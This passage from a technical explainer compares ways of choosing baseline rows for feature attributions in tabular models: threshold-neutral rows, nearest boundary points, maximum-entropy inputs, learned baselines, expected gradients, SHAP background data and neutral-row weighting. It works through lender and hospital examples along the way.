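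The researchers also collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed cases with and without explanations. Neither the mean row nor the zero row measurably improved the accuracy of their decisions. Reviewers tended to find the zero-row explanations confusing, but with mean-row explanations, the odds of a higher confidence rating were about 1.5 times those without an explanation. A mean row may therefore seem to work well in practice mainly because people find it convincing.

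### A row at the decision threshold

Izzo and colleagues choose a baseline row by the model's output for it. They call an output α neutral if the user's decision depends on whether the prediction is above or below α. If a lender refuses everyone with a predicted risk above 0.3, then α is 0.3. When the model's output for the baseline row is 0.3, a refused applicant's attributions add up to the amount by which their predicted risk exceeds 0.3. A lender using the same model with a threshold of 0.5 would need a different baseline.

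A model with several continuous columns usually has infinitely many rows with the same output. To narrow them down, Izzo and colleagues define a "space of fair baselines", in which every column sits at a comparable point of its own distribution. Let θⱼ be the model's weight for column j, and let Cⱼ⁻¹(p) be the value that a share p of the column's entries fall below. For each p between 0 and 1, the fair row has

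xⱼ = Cⱼ⁻¹(p) if θⱼ > 0, and xⱼ = Cⱼ⁻¹(1 − p) if θⱼ ≤ 0

At p = 0.3, each column that raises the output is at its 30th percentile and each column that lowers it is at its 70th.

Take a lender whose model, with amounts in thousands of dollars, is

risk = 0.5 + 0.01 × debt − 0.005 × income

Suppose debts are spread evenly from 0 to 50 and incomes from 0 to 100. The fair row for p then has a debt of 50p and an income of 100(1 − p), and its risk is exactly p. With a threshold of 0.3, the baseline is an applicant with a debt of 15 and an income of 70. An applicant with a debt of 50 and an income of 90 has a risk of 0.55. Debt contributes +0.35 and income contributes −0.10, for a total of 0.25, the amount by which the applicant's risk exceeds the threshold.

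Izzo and colleagues prove that a neutral row of this kind always exists for a single-layer network, which passes one weighted sum through a function that never falls as the sum rises. The network's output is the lowest possible at p = 0, where every column has the value that lowers it most, and the highest possible at p = 1. If the output changes continuously in between, it takes every intermediate value, including α. If the function always rises with the sum, only one fair row is neutral.

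The proof also gives the search procedure. The program starts at p = 0, raises p in small steps, and stops when the output is within a chosen tolerance of α. In practice it reads the percentiles from the data.

The argument holds only for columns whose values vary continuously, which categorical columns do not. The employment model from the previous section, 0.6 − 0.4 × employed, gives real applicants a risk of either 0.2 or 0.6. As p rises, employment switches from yes to no and the risk jumps from 0.2 to 0.6, so a lender with a threshold of 0.5 has no neutral applicant. In a model with more columns, the others may make 0.5 reachable, but the proof no longer guarantees it. For a column of category codes, even the 30th percentile is meaningless, because it depends on how someone numbered the categories.

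The percentiles also come from each column separately. If people with high incomes in the lender's data nearly always have large debts, an applicant with a debt of 15 and an income of 70 would be unusual. "Fair" describes only how the columns share the distance to the threshold, not whether the row is typical.

### Deeper networks and the tests

In a deeper network, a column has no single weight. A higher income might raise the output through one hidden unit and lower it through another. Izzo and colleagues therefore treat each unit as a small single-layer network and work backwards. They first look for values of the last hidden layer that make the output neutral. Each value then becomes the target for the unit that produces it, and they repeat the search one layer down until they reach the columns. The units above may require different values from the same unit, so they make a separate copy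 of it for each one.

Each copy of a unit in the first hidden layer gets its own baseline row. With one output and ten units per hidden layer, that makes 10 rows for one hidden layer, 100 for two and 1,000 for three. Izzo and colleagues acknowledge that the computation needed for the search grows exponentially with the number of hidden layers.

They then join the copies into one large network that computes the same function and takes all these rows at once. Shapley values computed this way are still relative to the threshold, but the baseline no longer describes a single applicant, because different parts of the network receive different applicants. The method therefore loses much of the appeal of a single row.

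Izzo and colleagues tested the method on 100 synthetic data sets, each with five independent columns, and on a data set about credit-card defaults with 23 columns. They set α to 0.5. One test removed the most important columns and recorded the absolute log-odds of the prediction G,

|ln(G / (1 − G))|

which is 0 when G is 0.5. Only the neutral baseline made this measure fall steadily to zero on all the data. That is hardly surprising, since they had chosen the baseline to produce an output of 0.5.

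Their other test is more informative. They replaced the columns ranked most important with averages, retrained the network and measured how much its performance dropped. On the synthetic data, averaging attributions over baselines drawn from the data did best, followed by the zero row and the neutral baseline. On the credit-card data, the neutral baseline did best. Retraining took so much computation that the researchers used only 300 of the 29,351 credit-card cases, half of them defaults. They concluded that the neutral baseline and the drawn baselines rank columns about equally well, which seems right for such a small test.

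### Two neutral patients, two explanations

A neutral output doesn't identify a row, and the choice among neutral rows can change an explanation completely. Suppose the hospital treats patients whose risk is above 1.8. The 50-year-old with a blood sugar of 60 has a risk of 2, so the attributions must add up to 0.2. Here are two patients exactly at the threshold:

| Neutral row (blood sugar, age) | Risk of that row | Attribution of blood sugar | Attribution of age |
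|---|---|---|---|
| (120, 40) | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | 0 | +0.2 |
| (90, 90) | 0 + 1.8 = 1.8 | +1 | −0.8 |

With the 40-year-old as the baseline, the explanation attributes the patient's need for treatment entirely to age. With the 90-year-old, it attributes the need to blood sugar, and being fairly young offsets most of the danger. The two explanations differ on which column matters and on whether age counts for or against the patient. Both satisfy completeness, and the hospital's threshold gives no reason to prefer either.

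Izzo and colleagues anticipated part of this problem, so they restricted the search to fair rows. But the restriction assumes that each column pushes the output in only one direction. Blood sugar is dangerous when it is too low or too high, so neither the 30th nor the 70th percentile of blood sugar corresponds to a given age. Their method for deep networks avoids this difficulty only by abandoning the use of a single baseline row.

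The *TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) likewise starts from a reference output, such as equal probabilities for all classes. It picks the training rows whose outputs are closest to that reference and generates altered versions whose outputs match it. This produces several neutral rows instead of one, and averaging over them would require choosing a weight for each.

### The nearest neutral row

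Morasso and colleagues pick a separate baseline for each case. They require a row that lies on the decision boundary, resembles the training data, and is as close as possible to the case being explained. The earlier *Robust Models Are More Interpretable Because Attributions Look Normal* (2021) also used the nearest boundary point as the baseline for integrated gradients. According to that paper, the nearest point captures only one segment of the boundary, and even a small network has many segments near any case.

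The search by Morasso and colleagues works for models with two classes. It starts from a row and checks which class the network predicts. Then it moves part of the way towards a random training row from the other class, taking a longer step the further the prediction is from 0.5. It repeats these steps until the prediction is within a set tolerance of 0.5. Moving towards real training rows keeps the search in the region where the network had training examples. The user collects many boundary points this way and selects the one nearest to the case being explained.

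If the network's output is continuous, a straight line between rows that it assigns to different classes must cross the boundary. The search can still loop, so the researchers allow its steps to shrink over time. If the steps shrink too quickly, the search can stall before reaching the boundary.

Morasso and colleagues tried this on four synthetic data sets. Two had two columns, one had three, and the last consisted of 2,500 simulated brain images in which 53 of 5,290 pixels carried information. On the two-column data, the points they found matched the boundary drawn by an exact method. They then compared the nearest boundary point with a distant one and got different attributions, although both points were neutral. The path from the distant point crossed the boundary more than once, which mixed in gradients from other segments. The nearest point gave only positive attributions, which the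 researchers treat as a sign of a better baseline.

In a linear model, though, the attributions that a case gets from the nearest point can never have opposite signs. Moving straight from the boundary to the case changes each column in proportion to its weight wᵢ. The column's attribution is its weight times that change, or

t × wᵢ²

where the size of t depends on the distance to the boundary. For a case above the threshold t is positive, so no column can count against the prediction, and for a case below it t is negative. The lender's applicant with a debt of 50 and an income of 90 shows what this hides:

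| Neutral applicant (debt, income) | Attribution of debt | Attribution of income |
|---|---|---|
| Fair row (15, 70) | +0.35 | −0.10 |
| Nearest row (30, 100) | +0.20 | +0.05 |

The applicant's high income counts in their favour when the baseline is the fair row, but against them when it is the nearest row, because an even higher income would have lowered the risk. Using the nearest row is reasonable for finding the smallest change that would bring the risk down to the threshold, but it doesn't show what the lender liked about the application.

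"Nearest" also depends on the units, which matters little for pixels and a great deal for tables. For the hospital patient, the nearest neutral row changes when the table records age in decades instead of years:

| Unit for age | Nearest neutral patient | Attribution of blood sugar | Attribution of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Blood sugar 62.9, age 49.1 | +0.18 | +0.02 |
| Decades | Blood sugar 60.3, age 41.0 | +0.02 | +0.18 |

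If age is measured in decades, a nine-year difference is a distance of only 0.9, so the search for a baseline row changes age and barely changes blood sugar. Standardising the columns makes the choice of units irrelevant, but the attributions then depend on how widely each column varies in the training data.

### The most uncertain prediction

For models with any number of classes, Tan (2022), in *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, proposes the input about which the network is least certain. The measure is the entropy of the class probabilities P₁, P₂ and so on:

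H = −Σ Pᵢ ln Pᵢ

For two classes, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give an entropy of about 0.33, and equal probabilities give the maximum, about 0.69. The baseline is the input that maximises this entropy. A program can find it by starting from some input and repeatedly adjusting the values to raise the entropy. One search per model is enough because the result does not depend on the case being explained.

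The main evidence for tables comes from small artificial ones that Tan generated, in which some columns jointly determined the label and the others were irrelevant. The relevant columns should therefore have high attributions and the irrelevant ones should have attributions near 0. Each table had 10,000 rows, most of them duplicates, and a two-layer network learned to label every row correctly. Tan then computed integrated gradients with every possible baseline that had the same value in all columns.

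The attributions were closest to the known answers when the baseline was about the value where the network's entropy peaked. Baselines of zeros, lowest values, highest values and random values gave clearly larger errors. The result was the same whichever row Tan explained. But these tables are unusually similar to images because a single number makes sense in all of their columns, which wouldn't be true of a table with columns for age and blood sugar.

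Tan's remaining tests used images. On handwritten digits with a fully connected network, the maximum-entropy baseline scored 0.321 in an ablation test, and no other baseline scored above 0.277. On small colour photographs with a ResNet18, Gaussian noise scored 0.451, slightly better than the maximum-entropy baseline's 0.445, while a random heat map scored 0.322. The test replaced pixels with values from the maximum-entropy baseline, which should have given that baseline an advantage.

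With two classes, the most uncertain rows are those on the 50% boundary, which brings back the problem of the two patients. The search returns one of these rows, and which one can depend on where it starts.

Equal probabilities can also represent ignorance poorly. In the hospital example from the previous section, 10% of patients had the disease, so someone who knew nothing about a patient should estimate 10%. A predicted risk of 50% would cause alarm. The maximum-entropy baseline ignores how common each class is, and it does not apply to a model that predicts a quantity instead of class probabilities.

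### A reference among predictions

*FRInGe* (Martino and Tschiatschek, 2026) adopts Tan's idea but specifies only the reference prediction, not the input. For a classifier with 1,000 classes, the reference is a probability of 0.001 for each class. The method starts with the image being explained and gradually changes it so that the network's prediction approaches the reference.

With the square roots of the class probabilities as coordinates, every prediction is a point on a sphere, because the squares of the coordinates add up to 1. FRInGe draws the shortest arc on this sphere from the current prediction to the reference, marks waypoints along it, and squares their coordinates to get probabilities back. For two classes, the midpoint of the arc between a 90/10 prediction and a 50/50 one is about 72/28.

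At each waypoint, the method looks for a small change to the image that moves the prediction in the right direction. It limits how much the prediction and the pixels can change in one step, and it favours smooth changes to avoid speckling the image. To get each pixel's attribution, the method multiplies the pixel's gradient by its change in value at each step and sums the results, as in integrated gradients but along a curved path.

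The method still ends at a particular image, which acts as the baseline. Apart from numerical error, completeness holds relative to that image's score, even if the prediction has not reached the reference. Martino and Tschiatschek therefore report how closely the prediction matches the reference separately from the completeness error. Tightening the limit on pixel changes usually reduced the completeness error but left the final prediction further from the reference.

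Experiments on ImageNet photographs compared FRInGe with ten existing methods on six networks. FRInGe had the highest average on five of the networks in an insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the attributions match the changes in the network's confidence. On ResNet-18, it scored 0.597, compared with 0.443 for integrated gradients. In the ordinary insertion test, which mainly checks the ranking of the pixels, a method based on blurring scored 0.563, compared with 0.492 for FRInGe. The tests used blurred pixels as filler, which may have favoured the blurring method.

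None of this shows that FRInGe works on tables, and Martino and Tschiatschek say that uses beyond images need separate validation. Unlike pixels, table columns have no neighbours, so FRInGe would have to drop its preference for smooth changes. The limit on how far an input may move would also depend on the columns' units, as the search for the nearest neutral patient does. A step could also turn a loan's purpose into a mix of two purposes.

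The method's reference need not be uniform, which would suit tables well. Martino and Tschiatschek suggest, for example, a tie between two chosen classes, and the hospital could similarly use a 10% chance of disease. This would fix the base-rate problem, but different routes could still end at different patients with the same 10% risk.

### Values that make the explanation simpler

Ren and colleagues choose baseline values by how simple they make the explanation, whatever the model outputs for the baseline row. Their product example, which appeared earlier without the factor w, shows the reasoning:

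f = w(x_p − 2)(x_q − 3), with the input x_p = 3 and x_q = 4

With baseline values of 2 and 3, the explanation is a single joint effect, and each variable gets 0.5w. With values of 1 and 1, that effect splits into several, and the variables get −w and 0. Ren and colleagues prove that in a product like this, m wrong baseline values can split one effect into up to 2ᵐ effects.

This criterion can rule out a baseline row even when its output is neutral. The baselines (2, 1) and (2, 3) both give an output of 0, but the Shapley values for (2, 1) are −0.5w for x_p and 1.5w for x_q, because the baseline value of x_q doesn't cancel its factor.

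As with images, the search for baseline values penalises effects that involve few variables. Ren and colleagues tested it on 100 functions they had generated, in which each variable was 0 or 1 and they could work out the correct baseline from the formula. The learned values were on the correct side of 0.5 in 98% to 99% of cases, compared with 87% to 92% on a set of more complicated functions from other researchers. Ren's team could determine the correct baseline for only 61 of the 92 variables in that second set, partly because some variables did not interact with any others.

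The hospital and lender models have no interactions, so a wrong baseline has no joint effect to break up. The method would instead penalize each column's own effect, and its search would tend towards a value with a typical effect in the data, similar to a median row. The method therefore gives no independent reason to call one baseline correct for these models.

Even when the correct baseline is supposedly known, it can depend on how the model's formula is written. One test model contains the term 1.15(x₅ − 0.91), and Ren and colleagues take 0.91 as the correct baseline for x₅. When x₅ is 1, they count an attribution of 0.10 as right and the zero baseline's 1.15 as wrong. But the term can also be written as 1.15x₅ − 1.05, which is the same function and suggests a baseline of 0. In their comparison, the "optimal" baseline values produced correct Shapley values for 100% of variables, the zero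 row for 83% and the mean row for 73%. The 100% is nearly guaranteed because the same rule defines both the baseline and the correct attributions.

### Learned values on income and credit data

Ren and colleagues also learned baselines for networks trained on two real tables, one on income with 12 columns and one on credit with 20. They ran each search from zeros and again from the means, and the two runs usually ended at nearly the same values. A few columns had more than one solution. To explain how this can happen, the researchers give a function that adds two products, one containing the factor a − 0.5 and the other the factor a + 0.5. Setting a to 0.5 removes the first product and setting it to −0.5 removes the second, so the two values are equally good baselines for a. Learning can therefore leave more than one candidate baseline, though far fewer than a decision threshold does.

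The computation took about an hour for the income network and an hour and a half for the credit network on one graphics card. That is acceptable for a model that stays in use for months, since the same values can be used for every case.

On the income data, attributions with the zero row and the mean row conflicted with those from all the other methods Ren and colleagues tried. The learned values made occupation more influential than marital status, which Ren and colleagues found somewhat consistent with life experience. In one case, the network predicted that a person with no capital gains earned more than $50,000 a year. For this person, SAGE, which fills in absent columns with varying values instead of one fixed row, gave capital gain a large positive attribution. Ren and colleagues consider this abnormal because having no capital gains should not be evidence of a high income.

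The objection is plausible, but it concerns how incomes work, not what this network learned. The network could have learned from its training data that people with small capital gains earn less than people with none, in which case a positive attribution would be correct. Running the network on the same person with several values for capital gains would show whether it had.

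## Choosing a set of baseline rows for a table

A developer who can't justify any single baseline row can use many rows and average the results. The developer then asks why the model predicts this risk for this patient rather than the risk it usually predicts for some group, and no longer needs to find a patient who carries no information.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* presents the idea as another way to represent missingness. Instead of assuming that an unknown feature value is 0, we can assume only that it follows some distribution. But according to the article, this may just postpone the problem, because someone now has to choose the distribution.

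### Expected gradients

Expected gradients averages integrated gradients over a baseline distribution D:

φᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

Here E is the average over random draws of a baseline row x′ from D and a number α between 0 and 1. Integrated gradients takes many steps along the path from one baseline. Gabriel Erion and colleagues, who proposed expected gradients, noticed that one average can cover both the baselines and the points along each path. A program therefore draws one row and one α, computes one gradient, and repeats this a few hundred times. The exact attributions add up to the output for the explained case minus the average output over D.

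The hospital patient with a blood sugar of 60 and an age of 50 has a risk of 2. Suppose the comparison group consists of two equally weighted patients, both aged 40, with blood sugars of 90 and 150.

| Baseline (blood sugar, age) | Risk at the baseline | Attribution of blood sugar | Attribution of age |
|---|---|---|---|
| (90, 40) | 0.8 | +1 | +0.2 |
| (150, 40) | 4.8 | −3 | +0.2 |
| Average over the two rows | 2.8 | −1 | +0.2 |
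| The average row (120, 40) | 1.8 | 0 | +0.2 |

Expected gradients and the average row give blood sugar different attributions because risk rises on both sides of 90. The patient's blood sugar adds 1 to the risk. Blood sugar adds 0 for one member of the group and 4 for the other, or 2 on average, so expected gradients gives −1. The average of the two rows has a blood sugar of 120, which adds only 1, so using that row as the baseline gives 0. The two calculations would agree in a linear model.

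The −1 is a correct comparison with this group, but a doctor could misread it as badly as the −8 from the row of zeros. It means that low blood sugar endangers this patient less than blood sugar endangers the group on average, but half of the group is in serious danger. The average also hides the fact that blood sugar counts against the patient in one comparison and in the patient's favour in the other.

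Random draws add noise to the attributions. When the program draws the row (150, 40), blood sugar's contribution to the average is −12 + 18α, which ranges from −12 to +6. After 200 draws, the estimate of −1 still has a standard error of about 0.3, so the attributions won't add up exactly.

Comparing a case with a population also gives larger attributions to unusual values. Suppose a model counts the "yes" answers in two columns, and 90% of people have a yes in the first but only 10% in the second. For someone with both, the first yes gets 0.1 and the second gets 0.9, even though the model treats them identically. Sundararajan and Najmi count this as a failure of symmetry. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, reply that it makes sense, because the value further from its average moves the output further from its average. That seems right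 for explaining why a case is unusual, but it would puzzle a reader who expected the attributions to show how the model weighs its columns.

### Background data in SHAP

SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, asks the user for a set of rows called the background data. To find the output for a subset S of the columns, the program keeps the explained case's values in S and takes all the other values from a background row. It does this for each of the K background rows and averages the outputs:

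v(S) = (1/K) × Σₖ f(x in the columns S, bₖ in the other columns)

where bₖ is the k-th background row. When S is empty, v(S) is the average prediction for the background data, so this average is what the explanation starts from. The result is the same as computing Shapley values from each background row separately and averaging them. The patient model has no interactions, so SHAP with the two patients as background data also gives −1 and +0.2.

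Running the model on every background row for every subset takes time, so users often supply a random sample of their training data or the centres of a few clusters. Hentschel (2026), in *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, measured how much the choice of random sample affects the attributions. He drew a new background of 100 handwritten-digit training images 1,000 times, keeping the network, the explained images and all other settings the same. The attributions varied by about 10% of their typical size, and two runs shared on average about 92% of their ten most important pixels. An analyst who doesn't save the background data may therefore be unable to reproduce an explanation.

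The background also needs to keep each row's values together. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a model that multiplies two yes/no columns, in data where half the rows are (1, 1) and half are (0, 0), so the average output is 0.5. If a developer builds the background by shuffling each column separately, only a quarter of the rows are (1, 1) and the average output falls to 0.25. For the same model and a case with (1, 1), the attributions then add up to 0.75 instead of 0.5.

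A set of baselines doesn't have to come from the training data. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2023) also argue against a single baseline in *Rethink Baseline of Integrated Gradients from the Perspective of Shapley Value*. Their method, Shapley integrated gradients, uses the logic of the Shapley value to construct a set of baselines.

### Whether to keep the links between columns

Whole background rows don't prevent impossible combinations, because SHAP still mixes their values with those of the explained case. A patient with Gleason scores of 4 and 3 can end up with a grade from someone else's tumour. There are two ways to fill in the absent columns:

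- Independent replacement takes them from any background row, whatever the values in the columns that are present.
- Conditional replacement takes them only from cases that match the values present, so scores of 4 and 3 always come with grade 3.

As formulas, with X for a random row of the data,

independent: v(S) = E[ f(x in S, X elsewhere) ]

conditional: v(S) = E[ f(X), given that X equals x in S ]

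Researchers also call the first version marginal or interventional and the second observational. Independent replacement breaks only the links between present and absent columns. The absent columns still come from the same background row, so they stay linked to each other.

Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee defined SHAP in 2017 with conditional replacement, but their software approximated it with independent replacement because conditional replacement is hard to compute. Other researchers then tried to get closer to the definition. According to *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020), Kjersti Aas and colleagues drew the absent values from estimated conditional distributions, and Christopher Frye and colleagues used a neural network for the same purpose. Frye's group objected that independent replacement runs the model on "impossible data points", like the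 patient with the wrong tumour grade.

Janzing and colleagues argue that the approximation was right and that these improvements made SHAP worse. They distinguish a property of a person from the number entered into the model. A person's debt and income may be linked, but changing the debt figure in the model's input doesn't change the income figure. An explanation of the model should therefore set some inputs and let the rest vary as they usually do, which is independent replacement. This argument requires no knowledge of real-world causes, because the only causes involved are the model's inputs.

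The main example is a model that returns the first of two yes/no columns and does not use the second. In the data, the two columns always match, and both are 1 in half the rows. The model's output for a row with (1, 1) is 1, and its average output across the data is 0.5.

| Replacement | Column the model uses | Column the model ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.5 | 0 |
| Conditional | 0.25 | 0.25 |

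With conditional replacement, a 1 in the ignored column implies that the other column also contains a 1. If the ignored column comes first in the order, the expected output rises from 0.5 to 1, so its contribution is 0.5. If it comes second, it adds nothing. Its average contribution over the two orders is therefore 0.25.

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on linear models, including models fitted to smartphone motion data, and independent replacement had much smaller errors. But they defined the correct attribution as the coefficient times the distance from the mean, which is exactly what independent replacement gives for a linear model. The tests therefore show how far the two versions can differ in practice, but not which one is right.

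### Credit for columns the model never uses

Sundararajan and Najmi found the same effect in real data. They fitted a linear model of disease progression to a ten-column table of 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three columns: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Conditional replacement still gave attributions to the other seven. They warn that someone checking a model for fairness could wrongly conclude that it is sensitive to a column it does not use.

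Conditional replacement also needs rows that match the patient's values, and a precise measurement may match no other patient. Suppose every value in a patient's row is unique in the data. Once the calculation fixes any one column, the only matching row is the patient's own. The first column fixed is therefore credited with the whole difference between the patient's prediction and the average prediction, and averaging over all orders gives every column the same attribution. Sundararajan and Najmi report that adding a tiny amount of random noise to the diabetes data is enough to cause this, even for the column recording the patient's sex.

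One remedy is to accept near matches. The researchers counted values as equal if they lay within 0.1 or 0.2 standard deviations of each other, but the attributions changed with the cut-off, and there was no clear way to choose it. Aas and colleagues instead estimated a full conditional distribution, which avoids the search for matches but requires assumptions about how the columns vary together.

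Links between columns can even reverse the sign of an attribution. Another of Sundararajan and Najmi's examples is the model 100x + y, with three equally common rows: (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Raising y always raises the output, but conditional replacement gives y an attribution of about +16 for the case (1, 0) and about −8 for (1, 1). In these data, x is always 1 when y is 0, so a low y predicts a high x. The attribution to y combines this information about x with y's own small effect.

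### When explanations should follow the data

Chen and colleagues don't always regard credit for unused columns as a flaw. They fitted a linear model of five-year mortality to US health survey data on 25,535 people and left out body mass index. Conditional replacement still gave body mass index an attribution because it is correlated with columns the model did use, such as waist circumference.

Conditional replacement could help detect bias. A lender may remove a sensitive column and still have a model that depends on it indirectly through other columns. Independent replacement always gives the removed column an attribution of zero. Conditional replacement can reveal the connection, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a simple analysis of correlations can too. A nonzero attribution doesn't prove that the model treats anyone unfairly, since any correlation with a column the model uses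 can produce one.

They conclude that the choice depends on whether the explanation should be "true to the model" or "true to the data", and illustrate each with an experiment. In the first, they trained a model on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict which borrowers would default. They then let each applicant change up to ten columns to the average value, starting with the highest-ranked columns. The predicted risk fell much further when the ranking came from independent replacement.

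That result follows almost directly from the set-up. The experiment measured log-odds, and the model was a logistic regression, which is linear in the log-odds. Setting a column to its average therefore changes the log-odds by exactly the attribution that independent replacement gives. The practical point still holds, because a refused applicant gains nothing by changing a column the model doesn't use.

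The second experiment used measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients. The researchers picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random, simulated a drug response from those 40, and fitted a lasso, a model that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Rankings based on conditional replacement recovered more of the 40 genes. Spreading credit across correlated genes helps here because a biologist looking for genes to test in the laboratory cares little which one the lasso happened to keep.

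Conditional replacement spreads credit between correlated inputs. For example, in the model x₁ + 2x₂ + 3x₃, with inputs of 1 and averages of 0, independent replacement always gives the inputs credit of 1, 2 and 3. If x₂ and x₃ follow a bell-shaped distribution with a correlation of 0.8, conditional replacement gives 1, 2.4 and 2.6. With a perfect correlation, x₂ and x₃ would each get 2.5.

The gene result also depends on the model. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with an elastic net, a related model that keeps correlated genes together and so spreads credit among them. Its explanations reflected the correlations even with independent replacement. Someone who wants to learn about the data can therefore change the model instead of the explanation method.

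*True to the Model or True to the Data?* recommends being true to the model for most uses. *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021) objects that this cuts the model off from the context in which people use it, which is unhelpful for judging its effect on real populations. Two proposals try to avoid the choice:

- *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) sets features actively, as Janzing and colleagues do, but also counts the indirect effects that one feature has through others. This requires knowledge of which features influence which.
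- *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) splits the Shapley value, so that an explanation can cover both the model and the links between features.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, from June 2026, still describes the choice between independent and conditional replacement as a source of controversy. Independent replacement seems better for a person who wants to know why a particular model refused them, because conditional replacement can attribute the decision to a column that played no part in it. However, independent replacement also brings the model's outputs for impossible rows into the explanation.

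### Real rows with a neutral prediction

Neither form of replacement determines which rows belong in the background. In *Canonical Integrated Gradients*, Hentschel (2026) proposes using real rows for which the model's prediction is neutral, meaning the prediction one would make without knowing anything about the case. For a model that predicts a quantity, this is the average outcome, f₀, and for a classifier it is the share of each class, such as the hospital's 10% chance of disease.

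Izzo and colleagues also look for neutral predictions, but at a decision threshold, and they construct a single row. Hentschel's objection to a single constructed row is that it may lie where there are hardly any real cases. He instead averages integrated gradients over the data, giving more weight to rows with predictions close to f₀. The raw weight of row i is proportional to

exp( −½ × (rᵢ/τ)² ), where rᵢ = f(xᵢ) − f₀

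τ controls how quickly the weight falls as a prediction moves away from neutral. Hentschel suggests choosing τ so that 5% of the rows have predictions within τ of f₀. The last step is to make the smallest change to the weights that makes the weighted average prediction exactly f₀.

Suppose the hospital's average risk is 2.8 and τ is 0.2. Three patients have risks of 2.7, 3.0 and 4.8. Their raw weights are 0.59, 0.41 and practically 0, which gives a weighted average risk of 2.82. The last step changes the first two weights to 0.67 and 0.33, and the weighted average becomes 2.8.

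The earlier group of two patients also has an average risk of 2.8, but their individual risks are 0.8 and 4.8. The group is therefore neutral on average even though neither patient is close to neutral. Hentschel's method prefers groups in which each member is nearly neutral.

His main example is the model

f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂

where both features vary independently around 0 in a bell-shaped distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The average output is 2. The mean row (0, 0) has an output of only 1, because squaring makes the spread in x₁ raise the average. Consider the case (2, 0), which has an output of 1:

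| Baseline | Average output of the baseline | Attribution of x₁ | Attribution of x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean row (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All rows | 2 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Neutral rows | 2 | −0.56 | −0.44 | −1 |

The mean row gives the wrong total. The case's output is 1 below the average output but equal to the mean row's, so the total is 0. The other two baselines both give the correct total of −1 but divide it differently. Expected gradients over all rows attributes all of it to x₁. With neutral rows, x₂ receives nearly half, because neutral rows have an average x₂ of 0.44. Most cases have an x₁ near 0, where the model's output reaches 2 only if x₂ is about 1.

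Hentschel describes the difference between the last two rows of the table as a bias in expected gradients. It is a bias only if the neutral rows are the right comparison. The case's x₂ is 0, the population average, and many readers would expect an average value to have an attribution of zero. Selecting rows by their prediction also links x₁ and x₂, which are unrelated in the population. Among neutral rows, x₂ must equal 2 − (x₁ − 1)², so the attribution of x₂ partly depends on how x₁ enters the model.

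### Precision and the choice of rows

The neutral rows do give more precise estimates. When a program estimates attributions from a random sample of baseline rows, the result varies with the sample. In this model, the variance per sampled row is 7 for expected gradients (6 from (x₁ − 1)² and 1 from x₂) and 1.83 for neutral rows. Expected gradients therefore needs about 3.83 times as many rows for the same precision.

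The ratio does not indicate which explanation is correct. It was also much smaller on a network that classified handwritten digits, where the typical value was only 1.08. Hentschel attributes the difference to the heavy overlap between the digits that count as neutral and the data as a whole.

The companion paper on SHAP adapts the idea to software that gives every background row the same weight. The user chooses a number of rows, say 100. The program sorts the rows by prediction and takes the 100 closest to f₀, then shifts this window up or down until its average prediction is as close to f₀ as possible. The method uses no random sampling, so the same data and model always produce the same background.

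A reproducible background can still be inaccurate. Hentschel applied this version to the same two-feature model and obtained a background of 101 rows whose average x₂ was about 0.56, compared with 0.44 for neutral rows in the larger experiment with a million rows. A different training sample would have produced a different set of 101 rows, and he acknowledges that his method doesn't remove this uncertainty or address impossible combinations of feature values.

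Some models have no neutral rows. If half of the applicants in the earlier employment model have a job, the neutral risk is 0.4, but the model predicts only 0.2 or 0.6. Every applicant's prediction is equally far from 0.4, so all applicants get the same weight and the method reduces to expected gradients.

### House prices

The most realistic test on tabular data uses 2,930 house sales from Ames, Iowa. The data have 80 columns, which one-hot encoding expands to about 290. Hentschel trained a network on half of the sales to predict the logarithm of the price and explained its predictions for the other half. The neutral prediction was 12.014, or about $165,000, but the network predicted 11.948, or about $154,500, for the mean row. An explanation that uses the mean row as its baseline therefore starts roughly $10,000 too low.

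This made little difference to the overall ranking of the columns. When Hentschel averaged the sizes of the attributions over all the houses, the results from neutral rows correlated at 0.996 with those from expected gradients and at 0.995 with those from both the mean row and SHAP. He says they agree because the network is close to linear. Any of these baselines would do for someone who only wants to know which columns matter most to such a model overall.

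Individual explanations agreed less well. The column with the largest attribution changed in 17% to 20% of houses, depending on which baseline Hentschel compared with his own. So even when reasonable baselines broadly agree, the main reason a seller is given for a house's estimate could depend on the choice of baseline.

Explaining 1,000 houses took 1.5 seconds with 123 neutral rows and 18.7 seconds with expected gradients over 1,000 rows. Most of that difference comes from the number of rows. Expected gradients would also run faster with 123 rows, but its results would be noisier.

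Both are working papers by a single author, who chose the examples and judged the other baselines by their distance from his own. They make a good case that an explanation of a nonlinear model can account for the wrong total when the baseline is the mean row. The case for using neutral rows rather than the whole population is weaker, because it depends on accepting his definition of the question.

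### Groups chosen by the question

Hentschel calls his question the canonical one but recognises that people often ask others. Someone who asks why a bank rejected an application instead of accepting it should compare it with accepted applications, and someone who asks why a newborn girl's predicted adult height is unusual for a girl should compare her with other girls. Only the comparison group changes between these questions, not the attribution formula.

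The lender from the previous section shows how much this can matter. It computes risk as 0.5 + 0.01 × debt − 0.005 × income and refuses everyone whose risk is above 0.3. We also assume that the applicants' debts and incomes are unrelated. An applicant with a debt of 20 and an income of 55 has a risk of 0.425, so the lender refuses the loan.

| Comparison group | Average debt and income | Attribution of debt | Attribution of income | Total |
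|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 25 and 50 | −0.05 | −0.025 | −0.075 |
| All accepted applicants | 10 and 80 | +0.10 | +0.125 | +0.225 |
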